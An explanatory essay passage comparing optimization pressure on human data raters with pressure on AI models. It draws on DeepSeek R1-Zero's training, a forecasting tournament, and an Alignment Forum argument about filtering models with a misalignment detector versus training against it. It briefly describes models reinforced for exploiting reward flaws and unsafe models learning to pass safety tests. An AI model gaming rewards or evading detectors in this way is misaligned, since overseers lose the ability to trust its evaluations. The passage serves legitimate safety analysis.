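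The forecasting experiment resembles the monitoring of raters because half of its process score consisted of traces such as clicks and links. Its results are a reason not to reward traces just because they used to predict good work. But the researchers did not test the two halves separately, so nobody knows whether the trace counts or the ratings of explanations held people back.

Pressure also acts differently on models and raters, because training changes a model directly. DeepSeek scored 512 of R1-Zero's answers at each of 10,400 training steps, about 5.3 million in all, and used those scores to adjust the model. If an answer happens to exploit a flaw in the reward, training makes similar answers more likely, whether or not the model could describe the flaw.

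Raters respond to pay, the threat of dismissal and advice from one another. They may adapt after far fewer attempts than an AI model, because one person can work out a rule from a single payslip and explain it to a thousand others in a chat group. Workers for Outlier who rushed to beat a timer didn't need long training to do so. But raters can also misunderstand a rule, ignore it, or work carefully even when nobody rewards them for it.

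Keeping a check secret protects it better with human raters than in model training. Raters who never learn their scores have little to adapt to. A model never sees its monitor's rules, but training still adjusts the model based on every score the monitor gives.

A company can also change how its raters typically work without any of them changing their habits. If it keeps dismissing raters who paste text and hiring replacements, it will end up with raters who type directly into the box. Some of those it dismisses will have been careful workers who drafted their text elsewhere.

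### Filtering and rewarding

A signal used once to filter finished work exerts much less pressure than one that sets rewards. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes this point with a simple calculation. Suppose only 10% of the ways a developer might train a model produce a safe one, and a test passes 90% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones. If the developer ignores the test during training and discards every model that fails it afterwards, the chance that a model that passes is safe is

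(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

The developer would have to train between five and six models on average to get one that passes. If it instead trains a model to pass the test, and unsafe models can easily learn to pass, the chance that the model is safe probably stays near 10%, because the training makes unsafe models pass that would otherwise have failed.

The post also gives a human example. Alice wants to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French, so she asks strangers to translate a sentence, and the first person who can do it probably speaks French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, so people look up the translation before they reach him. A developer that examines old response times is in Alice's position, but announcing a bonus for slow, careful work would put it in Bob's.

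The calculation assumes that each way of training has an independent 10% chance of success. One reader objected that the chances are probably linked, so either most methods might work or almost none. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, points out that ordinary training already rewards many imperfect signs of good behaviour, and argues that some are more useful in training than held back from it. Filtering on a process signal does differ from rewarding it, but that doesn't mean developers should never reward one.

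| Use of the signal | With raters | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Once, on finished work | Remove suspect labels from a stored dataset | Choose the best of many finished solutions |
| Repeatedly, to select | Dismiss flagged raters and hire others | Discard a model that fails a test and train another |
| In every reward | Set pay for each task by how the rater worked | Train a model on scores for its steps |

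The pressure generally grows from the first row of the table to the last. A developer can move down the table without meaning to. If it filters one delivery of labels and then buys from the same vendor every week, the vendor will learn which work the developer rejects and may train its raters to avoid rejection.

Uesato and colleagues suggest relying on outcomes where a reliable and complete test exists, and on process otherwise. The first half of this advice applies to raters, since a developer can score their factual judgments against known answers. The second half applies less well to preference labels, which often have no known right answer, because a log of the rater's pauses doesn't provide a standard for judging the label the way evaluating each step of reasoning can.

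Holding people accountable for both process and outcomes looks more promising. In the tournament, forecasters judged on both were individually about as accurate as those judged only on outcomes, and their explanations were nearly as persuasive as those of forecasters judged only on process. A developer could similarly ask raters for reasons while basing most of their pay on accuracy. But nobody has shown that this would work as well for preference labels as for forecasts, which can eventually be checked against events.

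Discarding whatever fails a test until something passes is also much harder to justify with people than with AI models. A developer who discards a safe model by mistake loses only the cost of training it, but a careful rater dismissed by mistake loses their income.
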